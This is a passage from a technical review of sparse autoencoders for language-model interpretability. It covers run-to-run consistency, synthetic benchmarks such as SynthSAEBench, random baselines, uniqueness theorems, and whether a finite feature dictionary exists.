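Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that high consistency is achievable. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between runs. They tried several settings for each SAE design and kept the one with the highest agreement. The 0.80 is an average cosine similarity, while the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found is a share of latents, so the two results don't contradict each other. The SAEs in *Position* were also half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's and used the residual stream instead of MLP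 outputs.

How often a latent is active explains some of the variation within each SAE. In the same experiment, latents active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active latents. We would expect this if rare features provide too little training signal. But Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched latents were active more often than latents that recurred in every run.

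Sparsity matters too. The table shows results from Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
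| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

With the usual L1 penalty on the sum of the latents, ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstructed the activations less well at a similar L0. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain the difference, because the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explained about as much variance as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 and had far fewer unstable latents. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable, and cite earlier studies in which small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents.

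Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK ahead of ReLU. *Ablating Archetypes* cites Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that dead latents may be the reason. A dead latent gets little or no training signal, so training does little to move it towards the same direction in two runs. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average. Some researchers leave such latents out. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, counts a latent as alive only if its encoder weights and decoder direction have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

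The effect of width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. In Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share stayed below 5% at all three layers and all three widths they tested.

Some of the width effect may come from stopping training too early. Liu found that SAEs of very different widths on Pythia-410M reached similar agreement, relative to random dictionaries, if trained long enough. In the small arithmetic model, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. But longer training doesn't remove all the disagreement. For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion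 training tokens.

The threshold of 0.7 is also a choice. A stricter threshold reduces the share of stable latents in every design, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the designs still ranked in the same order.

### Two features that always fire together

One possible cause of disagreement is that the data don't determine the dictionary. Suppose the atoms a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1) are always active together, with coefficients x₁ and x₂ that can be positive or negative. Rotating both atoms by an angle θ gives

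b₁ = (cos θ, sin θ)
b₂ = (−sin θ, cos θ)

Every activation can then be written as

x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ = (x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ)b₁ + (x₂ cos θ − x₁ sin θ)b₂

For example, with θ = 45°, the activation (3, 4) equals 4.95b₁ + 0.71b₂. Every rotation reconstructs the data perfectly with two active latents, so the error and L0 are the same for the true atoms as for rotated ones, and two runs can end up with different pairs. The theorem by Nelson and colleagues excludes this case by requiring that any two latents sometimes occur apart.

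The usual measures would hardly detect this ambiguity for a pair of features. If we ignore signs, each direction in one perpendicular pair is within 45 degrees of a direction in any other perpendicular pair in the same plane. Their cosine is therefore at least 0.707, so both latents would still count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Averaged over all rotations, the cosine would be 0.90. Larger groups would produce visible disagreement. If 50 features always fired together, a direction from one randomly rotated set would typically have a cosine of only about a third with its nearest neighbour in another.

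### What disagreement can and cannot show

Runs can also disagree when the data determine the dictionary. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data built from 80 true features. The best-matching latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but the average between latents from two runs was only 0.77. Each SAE had found nearly all the true features, and the surplus latents lowered the agreement between runs.

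Separate runs can also disagree because the SAEs have too few latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, 30% of them shared, contain about 223,000 different directions in total. If the language model has at least that many features, every latent in both SAEs could be a true feature, and the runs would have learned different subsets. But if the model has exactly 131,072 features, the two SAEs can have recovered at most 65% of them on average, because two larger subsets would overlap by more than 30%.

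To show how a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example with 80 ordinary features and 20 whose atoms all lay in one plane. The ordinary features recurred in almost every run, while those in the plane recurred about 25% of the time.

Rotation within the plane probably isn't the whole explanation. If a run had 20 latents pointing in random directions in the plane, at least one would fall within the threshold of any given direction 99.7% of the time. The runs must therefore have had few latents in the plane, or latents that pointed partly out of it.

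The data also contained more information than the SAEs used. Gerasimov and colleagues selected samples with one active unstable latent, subtracted the contributions of the other latents, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were closer to the true atoms than the SAE's directions were. The unstable latents in this example were therefore at least partly a failure of the SAE, and they don't prove that the atoms were unrecoverable.

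### Agreement from a shared bias

Song and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery of the true features. The bound held in their synthetic tests, but a small change to the two-feature example shows that it can fail.

Suppose the coefficients x₁ and x₂ are always positive and neither is more than twice the other. All activations then lie in the wedge between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). Any two directions in the plane that enclose this wedge can reconstruct every activation with nonnegative latents. A TopK SAE with two active latents can achieve the same reconstruction error with any such pair, so separate training runs can learn different pairs.

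An L1 penalty does favour one pair. Of the pairs that reconstruct the data exactly, the narrowest, along (2, 1) and (1, 2), gives the smallest sum of latents. For the activation (1, 1), this sum is 1.49, compared with 2 for the true atoms. Runs that reach this solution agree perfectly, but each latent has a cosine of only 0.89 with its true atom. The greater stability of ReLU SAEs could therefore come partly from the penalty. Absorption also lowers the loss, so it can recur across runs too.

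Runs can also agree because they share an initialization. Archetypal SAEs build each decoder direction as a weighted average of cluster centres in the data, and the paper that introduced them reported that this made the dictionaries more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* notes that all of those runs began with identical decoder directions. With different random starts on Pythia-160M, the average cosine distance between nearest neighbours fell to 0.35 for archetypal SAEs after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all used the same random seed.

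Training methods can also create misleading agreement between runs. Liu found that resampling dead latents briefly raised the average similarity between runs to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the similarity then fell below the level reached without resampling.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) required the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal 1. For Gemma 2 2B SAEs with 65,536 latents, this constraint made the decoder directions more similar between runs and generally improved reconstruction. But a constraint that all runs share can also lead them to the same wrong directions, so the higher agreement doesn't by itself show that the SAEs recovered more true features.

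## What fails when the assumptions are broken on purpose?

In synthetic data, strict hierarchies and very unequal frequencies seem to do the most damage, while weak correlations do little. Researchers can measure this because they choose the true dictionary and can change one property of the data at a time. These tests are better for identifying methods that fail than for showing that a method will work on a language model.

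### A benchmark with a known dictionary

*SynthSAEBench* builds activations from 16,384 nearly random atoms in 768 dimensions. Its standard settings break several classical assumptions at once:

- On average, 34 features are active, slightly more than √d, which is 28.
- Frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
- Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees. Each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child can be active only when its parent is, and two siblings are never active together.
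- Weak correlations, generated from 25 shared random factors, link the features further.
- Coefficients are never negative. They average between 4 and 5, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

A typical atom has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The paper estimates that a billion features in Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much. The feature frequencies are flatter than those measured in SAEs, where exponents range from 0.57 to 1.20. Rare features also have plenty of data, since the rarest appears about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples.

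The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because the paper assumes that SAEs for language models are also smaller than the true dictionary. An ideal SAE of this size would learn the 4,096 most common features, about 25 of which are active at once.

The benchmark scores activity and directions separately. F1 measures how well each latent's activity matches that of its closest true feature. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different atom and averages their absolute cosine similarities. Random directions would have an MCC of about 0.15. The table gives *SynthSAEBench* results at an L0 of 25.

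| Design | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The activations contain more information than these SAEs extract, because linear probes trained on the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.97 for the same 4,096 features. Part of the gap comes from absorption. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both improved to an F1 of 0.82 when L0 was lowered to 20, below the true value of 25, and the benchmark's documentation attributes the improvement to absorption.

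An MCC below 1 doesn't always indicate a flaw in the SAE. The benchmark fills the trees in order of frequency, so the 4,096 most common features are 128 roots and 3,968 children. When a child never occurs without its parent, the data don't fully determine the child's direction, as the section on implication showed. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that the bottleneck is in SAE designs and their training. The F1 scores support this conclusion well, the MCC scores less clearly.

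### Why matching pursuit reconstructs better and recovers less

A matching-pursuit SAE, the design from *From Flat to Hierarchical*, picks latents one at a time, choosing each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. In the benchmark, it explained the most variance but had the lowest F1.

Matching pursuit explained 84% of the variance. By a rough calculation, an SAE with the correct atoms and coefficients for the 4,096 most common features would explain only about 77%, because about 9 of the 34 active features are outside that set. Matching pursuit must therefore have used some latents to fit parts of the activation that belong to other features.

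This is easy when there are many more directions than dimensions. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a remainder has a cosine of about 0.13 with it. Subtracting the remainder's component along that direction removes about 1.7% of its squared length, even if the latent is unrelated to the features that produced the remainder. In 256 dimensions, the figure is nearly 5%. An ordinary encoder is less able to use these accidental matches because it selects all its latents from the original activation.

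An experiment that varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 fits this explanation. With fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its F1 and MCC fell. The other designs explained less of the variance. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that this may be why simple linear encoders are hard to beat in practice, despite their known limitations.

### Changing one property at a time

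The other ablations hardly changed the ranking of the designs. Matryoshka SAEs usually had the best F1 and MCC, and matching pursuit had the best reconstruction.

Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1, had mixed effects on MCC, and raised the explained variance of most designs. Changing the number of shared factors behind the correlations made almost no difference.

However, the correlations were weak even at the strongest setting, because the generator shrinks all of them if any feature would depend too much on the shared factors. By the paper's formulas, this keeps the typical correlation between the underlying Gaussian variables below about 0.08. If two features are each active in 0.5% of samples, a correlation of 0.08 gives a co-occurrence ratio of just under 2. The ablation therefore doesn't test ratios in the hundreds, which related concepts could have.

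**Coefficient size.** When the standard deviation of the coefficients rose from 0.5 to 10, F1 and explained variance fell for every design, but MCC improved. Strong activations make an atom easier to find, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. The generator also replaces negative coefficients with zero, so at a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of a feature's activations have zero strength and no SAE could detect them.

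**Hierarchy.** A version with six levels below each root and two children per parent gave the same general pattern. This ablation deepens the hierarchy but doesn't remove it, so it can't measure how much the hierarchy lowers the scores. Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of smaller synthetic families, with up to 64 children and sibling correlations up to 0.6. Their formula for when one parent latent gives a lower loss than separate child latents still predicted where the child latents would disappear.

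### When an SAE learns combinations

A two-dimensional example shows what stronger dependence can do. Suppose every sample has one colour and one shape. Red and blue point in opposite directions along the horizontal axis, and circle and square point in opposite directions along the vertical axis. If all strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the samples fill a square evenly.

A red circle with strengths a and b has an L1 penalty of a + b if the SAE uses the true atoms. If the SAE instead uses the four diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "red circle", the penalty is √2 times the larger of a and b. Both dictionaries reconstruct every sample perfectly, but the average penalty is 1 for the true atoms and 0.94 for the diagonals, so training favours the combinations.

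The true atoms have a lower penalty than the diagonals once more than about 22% of samples contain only a colour or only a shape. In small training experiments with this kind of data, SAEs nearly always learned combinations when colours and shapes always occurred together, and still did in some runs when 75% of samples contained a single feature. In the first case, the loss function favours the wrong dictionary. In the second, it favours the true atoms over the diagonals, but training sometimes fails to find them.

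### Making frequencies unequal

Korznikov and colleagues also changed only the frequencies in the synthetic test from the first section. With equal frequencies, plain TopK had found nearly all of the 3,200 atoms, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had found almost none.

In the second version, frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, a factor of 20,000, with the same average number of active features. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered only 43% of the atoms, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features. If recovery strictly followed frequency, TopK would have found the features active in more than about 0.1% of samples, and the others would have found only those active in more than about 3%.

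Unequal frequencies therefore harmed TopK but slightly helped the other designs. This is probably because about 740 of the 3,200 atoms now accounted for 90% of all activity, which made the common atoms easier to find.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also tested the same four designs on the SynthSAEBench data. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka.

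Matryoshka came last here, but it had the best MCC of the five designs in the benchmark's own experiments, which didn't include plain TopK. The two studies measure recovery differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the reversal suggests that rankings depend on how researchers train and score the SAEs, as well as on the design.

### Random baselines on language models

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the usual scores on real activations could detect such failures. They trained SAEs in which the encoder weights or decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In a third version, with a "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

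The table shows BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a property of the text, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing replaces latents to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
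|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result somewhat when they say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. With only three training runs per version, a nonsignificant difference is also weak evidence that two versions are equal.

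The soft-frozen decoder also isn't fully random, because training can still move its directions toward the atoms. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any atom, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.09. The baseline therefore shows that an SAE can score well without recovering atoms accurately, but not that it can score well without learning anything about them.

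*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a trained Gemma 2 2B SAE among its latents. Probing accuracy stayed at 0.86 and automated interpretability at 0.79, because both measures use only the latents' activity, while a causal-editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Probing and automated interpretability therefore can't show whether an SAE has found the right atoms, which is what the recovery theorems are about.

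On synthetic data, Chanin also found that probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs with similar probing scores on a language model could therefore differ greatly in recovery. This weakens Korznikov and colleagues' inference that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the synthetic data. They based it on frozen TopK SAEs also scoring close to fully trained ones on Gemma, but TopK could still have an advantage in recovery that those scores don't detect.

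### What these tests can show

If an SAE fails on data that are sparse sums of fixed atoms, the failure can't be explained by the data violating the linear model. But the synthetic data may be harder than real activations in other ways. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the interference at an inactive feature is typically 0.45 times the size of a coefficient. It would be 0.29 in Gemma 2 2B if the atoms were random and 200 features were active, and it is 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. The equal-frequency test is still strong evidence against the three designs that failed, because plain TopK succeeded on the same data.

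Success on synthetic data is harder to interpret than failure because nobody knows which settings would make the data realistic. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges this for the number of features, their correlations, their hierarchy and the amount of overlap. Korznikov and colleagues chose a wide range of feature frequencies because the frequencies of SAE latents vary widely. If SAEs distort the frequencies of the true features, the synthetic data will have the same distortion.

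A method can also become too specialised for one synthetic dataset. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude redesigned an SAE for SynthSAEBench, raising F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and later to 0.97, which matched the supervised probes. Bussmann reported 0.989 with a method that switches off any active latent whose removal would barely worsen the reconstruction.

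These results show that the low F1 scores of standard SAEs were not a fundamental limit. But in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the author suspected that many of the high scores came from over-optimising for this particular synthetic model, and planned to test on a wider range of models.

### Which violations do the most damage?

No study breaks every assumption on the same data with the same SAEs, so any ranking of the violations by severity is tentative. Strict dependence is probably the most damaging, because it can remove the information any algorithm would need to recover the atoms.

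Unequal feature frequencies caused the largest measured loss from a single change, reducing TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%. The losses are mostly among rare features, and more data or larger SAEs might recover some of these features. Common features can still be recovered well, as in the simulations by Peng and colleagues, where only 8 features were active in 512 dimensions.

Crowding, meaning many active features and overlapping atoms in few dimensions, is probably third. In SynthSAEBench, the number of dimensions mattered more than correlation strength. But plain TopK succeeded under severe crowding when features were equally frequent, so crowding alone doesn't prevent recovery. Setting L0 too low can be just as harmful, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, but this is an error in the SAE's settings rather than a property of the data.

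Widely varying coefficients seem less harmful because, although they make it harder to tell when a feature is active, they can make its atom easier to find. Weak correlations do the least damage. A large common mean is hard to rank because it did great harm in Simon and colleagues' synthetic data but is easy to remove.

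## Is there a finite true dictionary to recover?

The recovery theorems assume that activations are built from a finite set of directions, but nobody knows whether this is true of language models. In text-embedding models, SAEs of very different sizes share many directions, as a finite set would predict. But some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to lie along curves, and larger SAEs often replace one latent with several narrower ones. Neither observation rules out a finite dictionary, and common training methods can split latents even when the dictionary is finite.

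### A uniqueness theorem

Peng and colleagues proved that if activations do come from a sparse dictionary, any other exact description is less economical. They assume that:

- Every activation is an exact sum of at most k of the m atoms, with nonnegative coefficients.
- The atoms satisfy the one-sided form of restricted isometry, so no combination of up to 2k atoms is too short for its coefficients.
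- Every possible set of k atoms occurs, with coefficients so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

Suppose another dictionary has m′ atoms, uses at most k′ of them at once, meets the first two conditions with k′ in place of k, and fits every activation exactly. By the theorem, k′ is at least k. If m′ = m and k′ = k, this dictionary is the true one, possibly with its atoms in a different order. If m′ is smaller than m, then k′ is at least 2k. A different dictionary is still possible if it has at least m atoms and sometimes uses more than k of them.

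The hardest part of the proof is showing that a rival with k′ below 2k can't have fewer atoms than the true dictionary. Because the coefficients are so varied, any k true atoms lie in the span of a single set of k′ rival atoms, so together they use fewer than 2k rival atoms. Any set of up to 2k true atoms is linearly independent, so it uses at least as many rival atoms as it has true atoms. Peng and colleagues show that these two facts are enough to pair every true atom with a different rival atom, so the rival has at least m atoms.

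For almost every choice of true atoms, the cost of a smaller dictionary is much higher:

k′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(m − m′)/m

With d = 4,096, a dictionary with 10% fewer atoms would need at least 411 of them on some inputs.

Real text can't meet the third condition. With m = 32,768 and k = 200, there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sets of k atoms, and many would combine features that exclude each other. The theorem also requires an exact fit, so it doesn't apply directly to SAEs, which always leave some error. The recovery principle allows for error, but it guarantees recovery of only the most common atoms.

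The theorem's atoms aren't necessarily the simplest concepts. Leask and colleagues describe data with three colours and three shapes. Suppose each activation is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction, with equal coefficients, and all six directions are perpendicular. Six atoms for single colours and shapes, such as "blue", can represent this data with two active at a time. Nine atoms for combinations, such as "blue square", can represent it with one active at a time. The nine-atom dictionary meets all the theorem's conditions with k = 1, but the six-atom one doesn't, because two colours never occur together.

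### Do directions recur across sizes, datasets and models?

If a finite dictionary exists, SAEs of different sizes should share its most common atoms. Peng and colleagues tested this on about 90 million texts, using embeddings from Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They called a direction persistent if every larger SAE had a one-to-one match for it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The last column of the table shows how many directions had a match in a second SAE of the same size, trained with a different random seed.

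| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a second run, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs persisted, which is a strong result because they had to have matches in five larger SAEs. Fewer than half of the directions in the 32,768-latent SAEs persisted, even though they needed matches in only two. Much of that loss seems to come from differences between training runs, since even a second SAE of the same size matched only 54.5% of the Gemini directions. More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

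In a second test, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of the data. Any two SAEs for the same embedding model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases. The SAE figures include comparisons between overlapping selections, such as the full dataset and its subsets. Principal components are also a weaker baseline than cluster centres would be, because components with similar variance can rotate freely when the data change slightly.

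Some latents recur across the two embedding models. Each model's largest SAE has 131,072 latents, and about 11,000 of them had a counterpart in the other model's SAE with an activity correlation of at least 0.7. These included latents for trade tariffs and for trigonometric half-angle identities.

These results are consistent with a finite dictionary, but shared training biases can also make SAEs agree. The results come from embeddings of whole texts rather than token activations, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

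### Why might training produce a dictionary?

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a possible reason for activations to be linear in a set of features. They consider a network trained to predict labels whose probabilities are

softmax(Wx)

where x holds the m true features and W is a fixed matrix. Let r be the rank of W, the number of independent combinations of features that affect the labels. If the activation has at least r dimensions, then at every global minimum of the training loss, the part of the activation that the output layer uses is a linear function of x. If x is also sparse enough for the underlying combinations to identify it, a sparse method can recover every feature from the activation.

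The theory allows more features than dimensions (superposition), as long as the labels depend on no more than d combinations of the features, where d is the number of dimensions. If the number of combinations, r, exceeds d, the best activation is generally a nonlinear function of the features. In simulations with r = 8, nonlinear networks predicted better than linear ones when d was 2, 4 or 6, and about equally well when d was 8 or 10.

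For a language model, the label is the next token, and its probabilities may well depend on more than d combinations of features. The theory also assumes, without explaining why, that the world has a finite list of features that determine the labels in this way. It explains only how a network could learn a dictionary that is already present in the data.

### Do larger SAEs keep splitting latents?

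Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that the units don't divide into simpler parts. They argue that SAEs don't find such a set.

To test whether smaller SAEs were complete, researchers inserted latents from larger SAEs into them. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE for GPT-2 small, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding latents like these usually reduced the smaller SAE's error, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Adding latents with a close match usually increased the error, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice.

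A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, to test whether that SAE's latents are atomic or can be broken into smaller parts. When applied to an SAE with 49,152 latents, a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents used about four of them to describe each decoder direction and explained 55% of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time.

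The missing latents aren't evidence against a finite dictionary, since an SAE with 768 latents would be incomplete if m were, say, 100,000. The decompositions are stronger evidence that the latents of large SAEs aren't atoms, although they left 45% of the variance unexplained. But the L0 of these SAEs may have been too low, which makes SAEs merge features. It stayed between 42 and 44 as the number of latents increased from 3,072 to 98,304.

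Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules and predict that they split into separate latents when the number of latents and L0 are both large enough. One latent in their 4,096-latent Gemini SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, which the largest SAE represented separately. The median cosine similarity between latents for words beginning with "a" and latents for their two-letter beginnings also fell, from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072. L0 doubled between these two SAEs, so we can't tell how much of the change came from width alone.

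Some splitting would continue even with a finite true dictionary. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studies the best possible dictionary under an L1 penalty, assuming that each activation gets its best coefficients rather than an encoder's. For example, the activation (3, 4) can be built from the true atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) with coefficients that add up to 7, but a single latent pointing along (3, 4) needs a coefficient of only 5. If latents are plentiful, giving this activation its own latent lowers the loss.

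The same argument applies to any activation that uses two latents with different directions. A wide enough dictionary therefore has one latent for each ray, meaning each direction from the SAE's offset in which activations lie. On cross-shaped data, which have four rays, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four latents. But almost every activation lies on its own ray if activations are sums of two atoms with varying strengths, or if they form a cloud with no sparse structure. In both cases splitting continues until each activation has its own latent, so splitting under an L1 penalty is no evidence for or against true atoms.

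Dorrell also derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet. For instance, one latent can't be active only when another is, unless their directions are identical. An SAE for GPT-2 small passed this kind of test for all 14 million pairs of its sufficiently active latents on the web text it was trained on, but failed for some pairs on code and on French and German Wikipedia. The best dictionary under an L1 penalty therefore depends on the dataset, whereas a true dictionary would be a property of the model. Passing the test doesn't show that the latents are true atoms, since an optimal dictionary for unstructured data would also pass.

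### Circles and curves

Some researchers doubt that single directions are the right units. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one continuous property, such as temperature or colour, and plotted the activations at layer 19. Days of the week formed a cycle, and colours formed a curved surface with hue varying around it. When they gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

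They describe an activation as a sum of points on a few such curved sets, called manifolds, instead of a few atoms. An ordinary atom is the special case in which the set is a ray. This model can still have a finite list of concepts, even though no finite list of directions matches them one to one.

Points on a circle don't single out a true finite dictionary. If an SAE uses one latent at a time, eight evenly spaced directions leave an average squared error of 5% of the circle's squared radius. With 24 directions the error falls to 0.6%, but no finite number of directions brings it to zero. If two latents can be active together, three directions can reconstruct the circle exactly, but any rotation of the three works just as well.

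A circle centred on zero also conflicts with the uniqueness theorem. If opposite points p and −p both occur as activations, and each is a sum of at most k atoms with nonnegative coefficients, then adding the two sums gives a combination of at most 2k atoms that equals zero. The theorem's second condition forbids such a combination.

Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary atoms can produce curved patterns if their activity is correlated. For example, suppose the seven days of the week have perpendicular atoms, and each day's activation contains its own atom with strength 1 and its two neighbours' atoms with strength 0.5. The cosine similarity is then 0.67 between consecutive days, 0.17 between days two apart and zero between days three apart. A plot of the first two principal components would show a ring even though the activations are sums of seven atoms, so a ring doesn't rule out a finite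 dictionary.

How SAEs represent these concepts doesn't settle the question either. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many latents each needed to reconstruct a concept. None used a small fixed group of latents whose span contained the concept's curve. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the space containing the curve, because many partly redundant latents each covered a section of it. For calendar years, though, most SAEs had some latents that were active every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Representing a year as a digit plus a decade looks much like summing ordinary dictionary atoms.

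The latents for one concept often don't have similar decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues could group the latents for days, colours and temperature by which ones were active together, but not by the cosine similarity of their directions.

### Could curved features use up most of an SAE?

If an SAE can keep reducing its loss by covering a common curve more finely, it may never get to rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of dividing h latents among features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The average loss is then

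p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and L(n) is the loss that remains with n latents.

Let pᵢ be proportional to i^(−α), as in the earlier discussion of frequencies, and let L(n) be proportional to n^(−β). (In the paper, the frequency exponent is 1 + α, so its α is one less than the α used here.) When β is small, extra latents keep helping, but slowly. In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain, so nᵢ is proportional to i^(−α/(1+β)).

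If α is less than 1 + β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to h. If α is greater than 1 + β, it grows only as h^((1+β)/α), so the share of latents that go to new features shrinks towards zero and most latents go to common curves.

Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for the surfaces of six- to eight-dimensional spheres. They speculatively estimated α from language-model scaling at between 1.07 and 1.34, which would be on the harmful side of the threshold. But the harm might be moderate, because a thousand times as many latents would still cover about 220 times as many features at α = 1.34, and about 880 times as many at α = 1.07.

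The toy SAEs described earlier use only about two latents per dimension when features vary in strength. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument that curved features are harmless. They are less sure about curves that ripple through many dimensions, where a few directions could not span the whole curve.

Decoder directions offer another check, because latents that cover the same curve finely should be almost parallel to their neighbours. Few latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had a neighbour that close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined, those neighbours were dead. In the vision model Inception-v1, many more latents were nearly parallel, though some may have been duplicates. The paper does not settle whether real SAEs waste latents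 by covering curves finely, since nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features.

### What each SAE design can detect

An SAE can also miss concepts because of its encoder. For each SAE design, *Projecting Assumptions* derives which activations can switch on a latent, and from this, which arrangement of concepts the design can separate.

| Design | Where a latent is active | What it can separate | What it handles badly |
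|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | concepts that a flat boundary can isolate | concepts surrounded by others |
| TopK | where it beats enough other latents | concepts in different directions, with equal numbers of dimensions | concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | near a learned point | concepts separated by distance | concepts not separated by distance |

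SpaDE, which the paper introduces, compares each activation with a set of learned points and can use a different number of latents for each activation.

In a two-dimensional test, each concept was a cluster of points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outlying cluster with an F1 of 1, but never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could isolate. SpaDE reached 1 for both. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it could use more latents than the cluster had dimensions, while the other designs adjusted the number of latents they used to the cluster.

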